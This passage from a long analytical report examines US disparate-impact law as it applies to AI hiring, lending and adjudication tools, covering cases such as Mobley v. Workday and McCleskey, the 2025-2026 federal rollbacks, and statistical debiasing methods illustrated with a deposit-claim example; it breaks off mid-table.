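A negative result from this search is valuable to a defendant, but it covers only linear models built from the available inputs. A different type of model might do better, and so might a linear model that uses one more piece of information about each applicant.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine what should count as a valid alternative. For a fixed set of past cases, it is nearly always possible to find a model with a smaller disparity and the same accuracy. That model may do no better on new cases, because the search can exploit chance patterns in the old ones. They conclude that a purely numerical definition won't work and that courts need some standard of reasonableness. Finding the best alternative is also computationally intractable in the worst case, though they offer evidence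 that practical searches can still succeed.

The obvious safeguard is to choose the alternative using one set of claims and test it on another. The size of the test set matters too. With 100 claims from each group, the standard error of the gap in the deposit example is about 7 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of 5 points may be due to chance.

A smaller disparity doesn't always mean anyone is better off. The agency could raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by refusing another 63 claims from A without upholding any more from B. A checker should look at how many deserving claimants in each group gain or lose, as well as the gap.

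Under Title VII the claimant has to show that an alternative exists, but the developer has the training data and computing budget to search for one. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the claimant's task harder by requiring "particular evidence" of an alternative that is equally effective for the employer. Its opinion inserts "an equally effective" in square brackets when it sets out the statute's third step. The 1991 Act instead refers to the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, which leaves both sides room to argue.

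A developer can avoid much of this dispute by searching before release and recording each rejected model's accuracy, its success rates by group and why the developer rejected it.

### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An internal EEOC memo then set out a plan to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm now expects the agency to let such claimants sue straight away instead of investigating their complaints.

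In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion can still violate the rule if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A model that learns to use postcodes as a proxy without anyone intending it would therefore not break the law as the Bureau reads it.

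Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike it down, arguing among other things that the Bureau did not adequately answer public comments, which numbered more than 60,000 according to NCLC. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

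The Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in its opinion on Title VII, issued on 9 June 2026. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind them, according to the law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The law firm Seyfarth notes that existing requirements remain in effect until the EEOC acts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have held a final vote on the withdrawal by early December.

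In October the EEOC voted to rescind related guidance from 2012 on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance matters for automated hiring because a criminal-record filter is one of the simplest rules an employer can build into software.

### What claimants can still use

Repealing the guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations, but the three steps would remain in Title VII. A Justice Department opinion can't amend a statute and doesn't bind the courts. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) reported that private claims survive. A checker can still use the ratio and z, since neither depends on the guidelines.

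Borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the Bureau's interpretation. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so lenders can't be sure the new rule will protect them.

Mortgage borrowers are in a stronger position because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but the repeal would not overturn the Court's decision.

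Several states offer further protection. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cites fair-lending statutes in New York and Illinois that courts and state agencies have read to permit disparate-impact claims. On the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there. Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. A company that uses one model nationwide may have to meet the strictest state's standard regardless of the federal rule.

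### Arguments for and against the doctrine

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly objects that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the department had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim. In the Office's view, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

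The opinion adds that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. That is probably true, but it shows only that the first step of the test is easy to meet. NWLC replies that the law forbids unjustified practices, not disparities themselves, and that an employer with a good reason wins unless a fairer method would meet its needs. It also argues that removing a pointless requirement helps everyone it excluded. If an employer stops checking credit histories for jobs that don't involve money, white applicants who once missed a student-loan payment benefit too.

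*Ricci* also differs from the choice between two deposit models because the firefighters had already sat the exam and stood to gain from the results, while a developer who compares models before release takes nothing from an identified person. It is unsettled whether that difference is enough to satisfy the Constitution, and a developer who picks Model 2 because of its ratio has clearly taken group outcomes into account.

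The dispute over credit is mainly about the law's wording. The Bureau argues that the ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex concerns a lender's reasons and does not mention effects. It also worries that disparate-impact liability would force lenders to balance race in ways that the Constitution restricts. NCLC answers that the Supreme Court interpreted the same kind of language in Title VII in *Griggs*, that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law, and that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for 50 years.

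Defenders of disparate impact have a better case in employment than in credit. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts in its opinion that Congress acquiesced in it, so the main argument there is over how demanding each step should be. Congress never wrote it into the credit statute, so its survival in credit law depends on how much weight judges give to history and to the statute's purpose.

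### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on disparate impact and AI concerns software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected by employers every time. He sued Workday, not the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

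In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. More than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss claims against Workday. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge also kept the California-law claims because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

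In September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the applicants are seeking permission to sue as a class. Their proposed nationwide classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The request is important because a disparity shows up only across many applicants, and one rejected person could seldom afford the data and experts needed to prove it.

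On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which give only the company's side. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The case concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built the features on different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

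Most of these arguments concern the first step of the test. If the features are three separate practices with hundreds of configurations, the applicants may have to prove a disparity for each, and the sample for any one employer could be too small to show one. If the court treats them as a common system, the applicants can pool their data. Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

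Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected whatever software the employer uses. A better test would compare the gap between groups' success rates at employers with the features to the gap at similar employers without them. For age, the data exchanged so far can't support that comparison.

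## Where disparate-impact reasoning fits adjudication

The three-step test applies to employers and, to a disputed extent, lenders. No equivalent federal statute requires a US court or arbitrator to justify a gap between groups' success rates. Someone checking an adjudication tool can still use the same reasoning, but a bad result will usually be a reason to fix the tool rather than grounds for a losing party to sue.

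### Equal protection requires intent

State courts and agencies must obey the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate impact doesn't violate the clause by itself. The claimant must also prove discriminatory intent, which the Court later defined narrowly to mean that officials chose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An agency that adopts a deposit tool to save money, knowing that tenants from group B will probably do worse, acts in spite of the harm.

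The leading case on sentencing statistics is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). McCleskey, a Black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on research by David Baldus and two colleagues on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. They compared cases by the race of both defendant and victim, and accounted for 230 other variables that might explain differences in sentencing.

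| | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |

In one of Baldus's models, which adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's own race made much less difference (1.1 times). Baldus testified that race had no effect in the very worst murders, where everybody would agree on the sentence, but that it mattered in the middle range, which included McCleskey's case. In that range, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims.

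McCleskey lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. The trial court had criticised the study for missing data and found that the effect of race became much less significant when the model included 20 more variables. The Supreme Court assumed that the statistics were valid but held that they could not prove discriminatory intent in McCleskey's case, because he had no evidence about his own jury or prosecutor.

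The majority also explained why it accepted statistics in employment cases but not here. In an employment case, a single employer makes the decisions, based on the qualifications for a particular job. Baldus had combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each free to consider anything relevant about the defendant. An employer can also explain a disparity in court, whereas jurors can't testify about their motives. Because discretion is essential to criminal justice, the Court required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

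McCleskey's second argument, based on the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, also failed. The Court thought Georgia's procedural safeguards were adequate and worried that accepting the argument would invite challenges to every kind of sentence, on grounds such as sex or even physical attractiveness. It suggested that McCleskey's arguments were better addressed to legislatures.

Some of this reasoning is weaker when software makes or drafts the decisions. A model that handles 2,000 claims is one decision-maker applying one formula, so it resembles an employer more than hundreds of juries. A checker can also rerun the model on altered files, whereas nobody can question the jurors. But a claimant would still have to prove intent, by showing that officials chose or kept the tool because it hurt a group. Keeping it after an audit revealed a large gap would be some evidence of intent, though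 probably not enough on its own.

### Courts that take federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funds. It therefore covers a state court that takes federal grants, but not a private arbitration body that receives none.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, but for decades Justice Department regulations also barred recipients of federal funds from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. A court's risk score could easily have fallen under that wording. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce these regulations, which left enforcement to the government.

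The government has now given up that power for Justice Department grants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), a final rule issued without prior public comment, took effect on 10 December 2025. The Department argued that its regulations forbade conduct the statute allows and pushed recipients towards racial balancing. It also described its enforcement of the rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic", so the repeal probably changes enforcement less than it changes the law.

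Other departments have followed. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules on 11 June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools in July. In September, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a judge had permanently barred two federal agencies from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities. No one appears to have challenged the Justice Department's repeal in court.

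Statistics can still help to prove intent. The U.S. Department of Justice kept a regulation under which recipients should have data on the race and ethnicity of the people they serve, and it accepts that such data may indicate deliberate discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, disparate impact is among the circumstantial evidence from which courts can infer intent. Audit results could therefore support a claim, but the claimant would also need other evidence.

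### Setting aside an arbitral award

A party who loses an arbitration has few ways to challenge the result. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, sets out the four grounds on which a court can set aside an award under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925:

1. Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
2. An arbitrator showed "evident partiality" or corruption.
3. The arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for instance by refusing to hear relevant evidence.
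4. The arbitrators exceeded their powers or failed to make a final and definite award.

The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for vacating or modifying an award are exclusive. Parties who worry about biased software can't add software bias to those grounds by contract.

Evans argues that bias from training data fits none of the four. Courts look for partiality in an arbitrator's relationships, interests and prejudices, and some ask whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator favoured one side. A model has no such interests, even if its training data disadvantage certain claimants.

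This argument concerns awards made by software alone. Evans thinks courts can't enforce such awards anyway, because "arbitrator" meant a human being in 1925. Some scholars disagree, including Imre Szalai, who argues that the Act is flexible enough to let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

The American Arbitration Association's tool avoids that dispute because a human arbitrator issues the award. The second part of *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that this arrangement is probably lawful as long as the arbitrator exercises independent judgment. The award is then enforceable, and the losing party may struggle to challenge it for bias, because a court asked about partiality would examine the arbitrator, who may have no prejudice, rather than the tool's draft. A party might do better to argue that the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted by signing the draft without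 properly reviewing it, but this would be hard to prove because the parties never see the draft.

Evans proposes that Congress deal with the problem directly if it ever authorises awards by AI. The law could require testing for bias and monitoring for disparate impact, and let courts set aside awards for systematic bias. It could also reserve some disputes, such as employment discrimination claims, for human arbitrators.

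### California's Racial Justice Act

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 takes up the issue that the *McCleskey* majority left to legislatures. The Act, which a later law made retroactive, lets defendants use statistics to challenge charges and sentences without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes two statistical routes. A defendant can compare either the charges prosecutors sought or the sentence imposed with those in similar cases in the same county. The Act also covers disparities by the race of the victim, the kind that Baldus found.

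A claim proceeds in stages:

1. The defendant presents facts that show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. People already in prison can begin with a petition they file themselves.
2. The defendant asks the court to make prosecutors hand over relevant data.
3. The court hears evidence, decides whether a violation occurred and, if so, considers relief.

Komarla cites a state committee that found only three statistical claims on which a trial court had ruled on the merits after a hearing. Courts denied two of them because they rejected the expert's method and the defence gave no examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. Some judges therefore wanted individual comparisons as well, even though the statute accepts statistics.

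Cost is another obstacle, since a defendant may need a statistician and a large database. Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit whose free platform contains 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer selects a set of comparable cases, and ordinary software calculates the disparity. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then writes a report for use in court.

The write-up matters because different measures can make the same gap look larger or smaller. In the deposit example, 65% of B's claims and 50% of A's failed. Two common measures give:

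Relative risk = 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3

Odds ratio = (650 / 350) / (500 / 500) ≈ 1.9

Both are correct, but a judge could easily misread the odds ratio as meaning that B's claims were nearly twice as likely to fail.

Komarla had the model write 30 reports, which human evaluators with training in statistics scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini also scored them, 15 times each. The human scores averaged 0.76 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.71. The reports were good at describing the limits of the data (0.94 from the human evaluators) and weaker at explaining why different measures disagreed (0.78). They were worst at explaining what small or unbalanced samples meant, with scores of about 0.6.

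That weakness could mislead a court. In one comparison of Mexican and white prisoners' sentences for property crimes, the odds ratio was 1.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 4.55. The data were therefore compatible with a very large disparity, no disparity, or a small one in the opposite direction.

The reports also scored a perfect 1.00 for attributing disparities to the system rather than to any group's criminality. But the model had been instructed to do this, so the score shows that it followed instructions, not that the data supported the explanation. A prosecutor would probably challenge that explanation first.

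The records cover only people who went to prison, so they would not show a disparity in who gets probation, like the one the U.S. Sentencing Commission found in federal courts. Komarla also did not test whether lawyers could use the reports well or whether judges would accept them.

### The EU's rules for judicial tools

The European Union regulates adjudication tools before anyone uses them. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI for the administration of justice as "high risk" and requires human oversight, transparency and record-keeping, as Evans notes. This category includes tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. Developers must also examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

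The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a developer still has to choose a standard of equal treatment and justify it. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. A developer should check which date applies.

### Selection rates in a case with two parties

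An employer who relaxes a hiring test bears most of the loss if the new recruits do badly, whereas in a deposit claim the landlord pays if the tenant wins.

Group B needed 50 more upheld claims to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the agency chose them at random from B's 650 refused claims, of which only 150 deserved to succeed, then on average about 12 tenants would recover money they were owed and about 38 landlords would pay money they did not owe.

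The result also depends on whether the checker groups cases by the race of the defendant, the victim or both. In Baldus's data, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants received a death sentence, so comparing defendants alone would suggest that Georgia treated white defendants more harshly. But when the victim was white, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a death sentence. The overall figures don't show this because most Black defendants were charged with killing Black people, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence.

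A checker should compare outcomes for each combination of groups, such as tenants from group B against landlords from group A. This leaves fewer cases in each comparison, so the results will be less precise. When tenants can win part of a claim, such as £400 of £1,000, the average share of the claim that each group recovers is more informative than a success rate.

### Claims of unequal merit

Employers can compare applicants who meet a job's requirements, but legal claims have no such common pool. In *McCleskey*, this difference was part of the U.S. Supreme Court's objection to the analogy with employment.

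The success rates in the deposit example have a ratio of 0.70 because adjudicators refused 150 good claims from B. Suppose instead that only 350 of B's 1,000 claims had been good, and that adjudicators had upheld exactly those. The ratio would still be 0.70, although every decision was right. Counting only the claims that deserved to succeed separates the two situations:

Prejudiced decisions: (350 / 500) / (500 / 500) = 0.70

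Correct decisions: (350 / 350) / (500 / 500) = 1.00

In practice, the checker would have to estimate these figures from a sample of claims that independent adjudicators have decided again.

Settlement also changes which claims are adjudicated. In the earlier variation where landlords settled many of A's good claims, the remaining claims succeeded 29% of the time for A and 35% for B. The ratio of these rates is about 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

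A checker who can't have claims re-decided may try to adjust statistically for differences between them, but the result can depend on which factors are chosen. If landlords exaggerate damage more often when the tenant is from B, adjusting for the damage they reported will hide part of the prejudice. Komarla describes the same problem with criminal records, which reflect earlier decisions by police and prosecutors as well as what the person did. The Racial Justice Act doesn't specify which factors to adjust for. The safest approach is to start with facts that neither an official nor the opposing party could have influenced, such as the length of the tenancy, and then show how the gap changes as other factors are added.

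### Precedent as a necessity

A court has a stronger argument than an employer that its practice is necessary, because following precedent is part of a court's job, while a hiring test is only a means of finding good workers. But that argument covers only what the law requires, not everything that earlier judges did.

No rule required the adjudicators to refuse 30% of B's good claims, so an agency that defended its tool as faithful to past decisions would be defending a habit. An arbitration body would have an even weaker argument, because past awards generally don't bind later arbitrators.

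The argument also fails where the law leaves a range of permissible results. When a statute allows anything from 40 to 60 months, a tool doesn't have to reproduce the average sentence that past judges gave to each kind of defendant. The appeal court in *McCleskey* defended disparities on the ground that two different results can both be lawful if they fall within a decision-maker's discretion. But if both are lawful, the law doesn't require the harsher one, so the developer can't call it a necessity.

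Prejudice in a binding rule is the hardest case. If higher courts require damages calculations that use race-based earnings tables, a trial court's tool can't ignore that rule. The tool should identify it so that the judge knows about it and a party can challenge it on appeal. If the rule exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, the judge and the parties may not notice it.

### Choosing between models

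Models 1 and 2 in the previous section each got 300 of the 2,000 deposit claims wrong when measured against past decisions. Their outputs would differ on between 100 and 600 claims, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

An employer can choose either of two equally good tests because no applicant has a right to the job, but a tenant with a good claim has a right to the deposit. If that tenant loses under Model 2 but would have won under Model 1, Model 2's better ratio doesn't justify that loss. The same objection applies to Model 1, however, since no one is entitled to benefit from its mistakes.

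A reasonable solution is to run both models and have a human adjudicator decide the claims on which they disagree, without seeing either recommendation. The human should also check a sample of the other claims, because both models may have learned the same prejudice.

An agency could reduce the constitutional risk of choosing a model for its ratio by instead choosing the one that agrees most often with independent adjudicators who don't know the parties' groups. In the deposit example, this would favour the model that upholds every deserving claim, which also closes the gap. The most accurate model won't always close the gap, but accuracy on the merits is easier to defend to a losing party than a group's total.

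### The case for and against the analogy

The strongest argument for applying disparate-impact reasoning to adjudication is that a model applies one policy to thousands of people, so comparing groups can reveal a pattern that no single claimant could see. Duha Ali's paper on algorithmic bias, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), applies disparate-impact doctrine to the principle of non-discrimination. It considers algorithms that inform sentencing alongside those that reject job applicants and borrowers.

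Disparate-impact reasoning fits benefit screening particularly well because one agency applies the same criteria to many claimants, and no private opponent loses anything when a person wrongly flagged for fraud is cleared.

The best argument against using disparate-impact reasoning in adjudication is that a court owes each party a correct decision in its own case. Suppose a deposit tool upholds 350 good claims and 150 bad ones from tenants in group B, along with all 500 good claims from group A. The groups' success rates are equal, but 150 tenants in group B lose money they are owed, and 150 landlords pay money they don't owe. An agency under pressure to improve its ratio could choose such a tool because it is cheaper than finding out which claims are good.

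This is a strong objection to using the ratio as a target, but not to using it as a warning. Even at a ratio of 1.00, the agency should have independent adjudicators check a sample of the claims, though perhaps a smaller one than at 0.70.

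## Correcting a model trained on past decisions

If a checker finds that a tool repeats old prejudice, the developer may be able to correct it instead of abandoning it. Debiasing is any change to data, training, model or output meant to reduce unfair differences between groups. The methods below suit models that learn from a table of past cases. Nearly all require a record of each person's group, at least during training.

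### Reweighting past cases

The least intrusive method leaves every record as it is but makes some cases count more than others. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each case a weight that depends on its group and label:

weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label) / (all cases × cases with both)

This equals the number of such cases one would expect if outcomes had nothing to do with group, divided by the number actually in the record. The deposit claims give:

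| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upheld | 500 | 425 | 0.85 |
| Group A, refused | 500 | 575 | 1.15 |
| Group B, upheld | 350 | 425 | 1.21 |
| Group B, refused | 650 | 575 | 0.88 |

During training, the computer multiplies the penalty for each case by its weight. In the weighted data both groups succeed 42.5% of the time, which is below the 50% who deserved to succeed. The method keeps the total number of successes fixed, so it can raise B's rate only by lowering A's. Kamiran and Calders defend this for scarce benefits such as loans and university places. It makes less sense for deposit claims, since upholding one tenant's claim doesn't use up anything another tenant needs.

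Balanced data also don't guarantee balanced forecasts. The earlier model can recognise a deserving claim and is given the tenant's group. In its training data, B's 350 deserving claims that adjudicators upheld now count as 425, and the 150 they refused count as about 133. The forecast for a deserving claim from B therefore rises only from 0.70 to 0.76, while the forecast for one from A stays at 1.00. If the model is given the tenant's district instead of the group, the gap between the groups' average forecasts for deserving claims shrinks from 19 percentage points to 15.

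Results on real data can be better. Kamiran and Calders tested a variant that duplicates or drops borderline cases instead of weighting them. They used US census data, on which a model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 16.5 percentage points apart. The variant cut that gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the sex column had not reduced the gap.

They also tried changing the labels themselves, which they call "massaging". The number of labels to change in each group is

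gap × (cases in A × cases in B) / all cases = 0.15 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 75

The developer would relabel 75 of B's refused claims as upheld and 75 of A's upheld claims as refused. Even if every new label for B were right, all 75 new labels for A would be wrong.

Kamiran and Calders proved how much accuracy a developer has to give up. Starting from a tool that matches every past decision, closing the gap in the deposit example costs at least 7.5 percentage points of measured accuracy. Three quite different tools would pay exactly that price:

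| Claims upheld, A and B | Agreement with past decisions | Correct on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 92.5% | 100% |
| 425 and 425 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 350 and 350 | 92.5% | 85% |

All three uphold only deserving claims. The last one achieves equality by refusing 150 deserving claims from A, and no one could tell from its measured accuracy or success rates that it is the worst of the three.

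A developer who believes that adjudicators wronged only B can adjust B alone. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes multiplying the weight of the disadvantaged group's successes by a single factor, chosen so that the group's ratio of successes to failures matches the other group's. Each of B's upheld claims would get a weight of 1.86, which makes B's ratio 1.86 × 350 / 650 ≈ 1 and the weighted success rate 50% for both groups. This works only if B's claims were as good as A's.

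### Altering the inputs

A developer can also change the inputs so that they no longer reveal the group. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, do this one input at a time:

1. Rank each person's value within that person's own group.
2. Find the value at the same rank in every group.
3. Replace all of these with their median, which for two groups is the midpoint.

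Suppose that landlords exaggerate damage by tenants from group B, so the median damage report is £600 for group B and £400 for group A. After the repair, the median is £500 for both. Tenants keep their rank within their group, so the model can still distinguish heavy damage from light. In a partial repair, the developer moves each value only part of the way, so a half repair would give medians of £550 for B and £450 for A.

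Feldman and colleagues also turn the earlier check for proxies, in which a second model guesses people's groups, into a test of whether a repair is needed. The developer averages the second model's error rates for the two groups. If even the best possible guesser has an average error above

1/2 − β/8

then no model that upholds at least a share β of the worse-off group's claims can fail the four-fifths rule. With β at 35%, the threshold is about 46%. Guessing from district alone is wrong for only 10% of each group in the deposit example, so the data can easily support a model that fails the rule.

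However, the repair would not work on district itself, because it needs values that have an order, such as sums of money. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their tests. Repairing each input separately can also leave combinations of inputs that reveal a claimant's group. The repair depends on group, so the developer has to know the group of every new claimant as well as every past one.

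The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. In US census data, a full repair lowered the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners from about 74% to 72%. In German credit data, the equivalent average fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

In the deposit example, removing all information about group would lead a model to forecast 0.85 for every deserving claim, because adjudicators upheld 850 of the 1,000. Both groups would get the same forecast, but only because the effect of the old prejudice would be spread across them. A tenant from either group with a good claim to £1,000 might settle for £850. Repairing the inputs also erases real differences between the groups. If tenants from one group had caused more damage, some landlords would lose money they were owed.

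### Training under a constraint

Both earlier methods change the data and hope that the model will follow. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead build the standard of equal treatment into the training. The computer minimises

error + λ₁ × (gap₁ − allowed gap₁) + λ₂ × (gap₂ − allowed gap₂) + …

Each gap measures a violation of the chosen standard, and each λ is the price of that violation. The procedure repeats four steps:

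1. Use the current prices to work out what it would cost to uphold or refuse each past claim.
2. Train an ordinary model to minimise the total cost.
3. Measure the gaps that remain.
4. Raise the price of the violations that are too large.

The method stops when changing either the model or the penalties would alter the result by no more than a small tolerance. Training requires data on each person's group, but deciding new claims does not. The method can enforce equal success rates or equal error rates, but not calibration.

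The finished tool is usually a set of models, and the computer picks one at random for each case. Agarwal and colleagues use randomness because it allows a better compromise between accuracy and equality. In adjudication, it means two tenants with identical files could get different decisions, which would be difficult to defend to the one who lost. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes, which would matter for a tool that can award part of a claim.

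The training is mathematically guaranteed to produce roughly the most accurate tool that meets the standard, but accuracy here means agreement with past decisions. If the developer requires equal success rates for the deposit claims, the three tools in the table above are equally accurate by this measure. If the developer requires equal error rates, the prejudiced tool that matches every past decision already meets the standard, so the training would leave it unchanged.

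### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes another way to build the standard into training, using two models. A predictor forecasts the outcome, and an adversary guesses the person's group from the forecast. To pursue equal error rates, the developer also gives the adversary the recorded outcome. If the forecast doesn't improve the adversary's guesses, it contains no extra information about the group.

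The computer trains both models at once. Let g be the direction in which the predictor's penalty rises fastest, and h the direction in which the adversary's penalty does. At each step, the computer moves the predictor's weights a little in the opposite direction to

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh

Removing the part of g along h keeps the predictor from accidentally helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder, and the developer sets the strength of this effect with α.

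Zhang and colleagues brought men's and women's error rates on census data to within about 1% of each other with little loss of accuracy. They warn that the training may not settle on a stable result and that their proof relies on assumptions most neural networks don't meet. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) also found that existing adversarial methods were often unstable, and that they removed only part of the bias.

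A simple test of adversarial training shows a legal difficulty. An ordinary model gave a weight of +0.7 to group membership and +0.7 to another input correlated with it. After adversarial training, the weight on group membership was −0.6. This negative weight penalised members of the group to offset what the other input revealed about membership, so anyone reading the model's weights would see that it treated people differently by group.

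### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how people use its forecasts. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set a different cut-off for each group. They calculate each group's error rates at every possible cut-off, then choose the combination that meets the fairness standard with the least expected harm from errors. The method requires past cases with forecasts, outcomes and groups, plus each new claimant's group. An agency could apply it to a tool it had bought, because it doesn't require the model's weights or training data.

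With the original deposit forecasts, the tool would uphold every deserving claim from both groups if the developer kept the cut-off at 0.75 for A but lowered it to 0.65 for B. The developer would find these cut-offs by requiring equal false negative rates, a standard that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity.

Requiring equal false positive rates as well would make the tool's decisions worse. Measured against past decisions, a tool that upholds every deserving claim has a false positive rate of 23% for B and zero for A. Matching the rates with the fewest wrong decisions would mean upholding about 115 undeserving claims from A, chosen at random. Landlords would have to pay these claims to offset false positives that exist only in the record. *Recovering from Biased Data* similarly finds that, in its model of prejudiced labels, equal opportunity can recover the best decision rule but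 equalising both error rates can't.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to measure what correcting a model would cost a hypothetical lender. They assumed the lender would break even if 82% of its borrowers avoided default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
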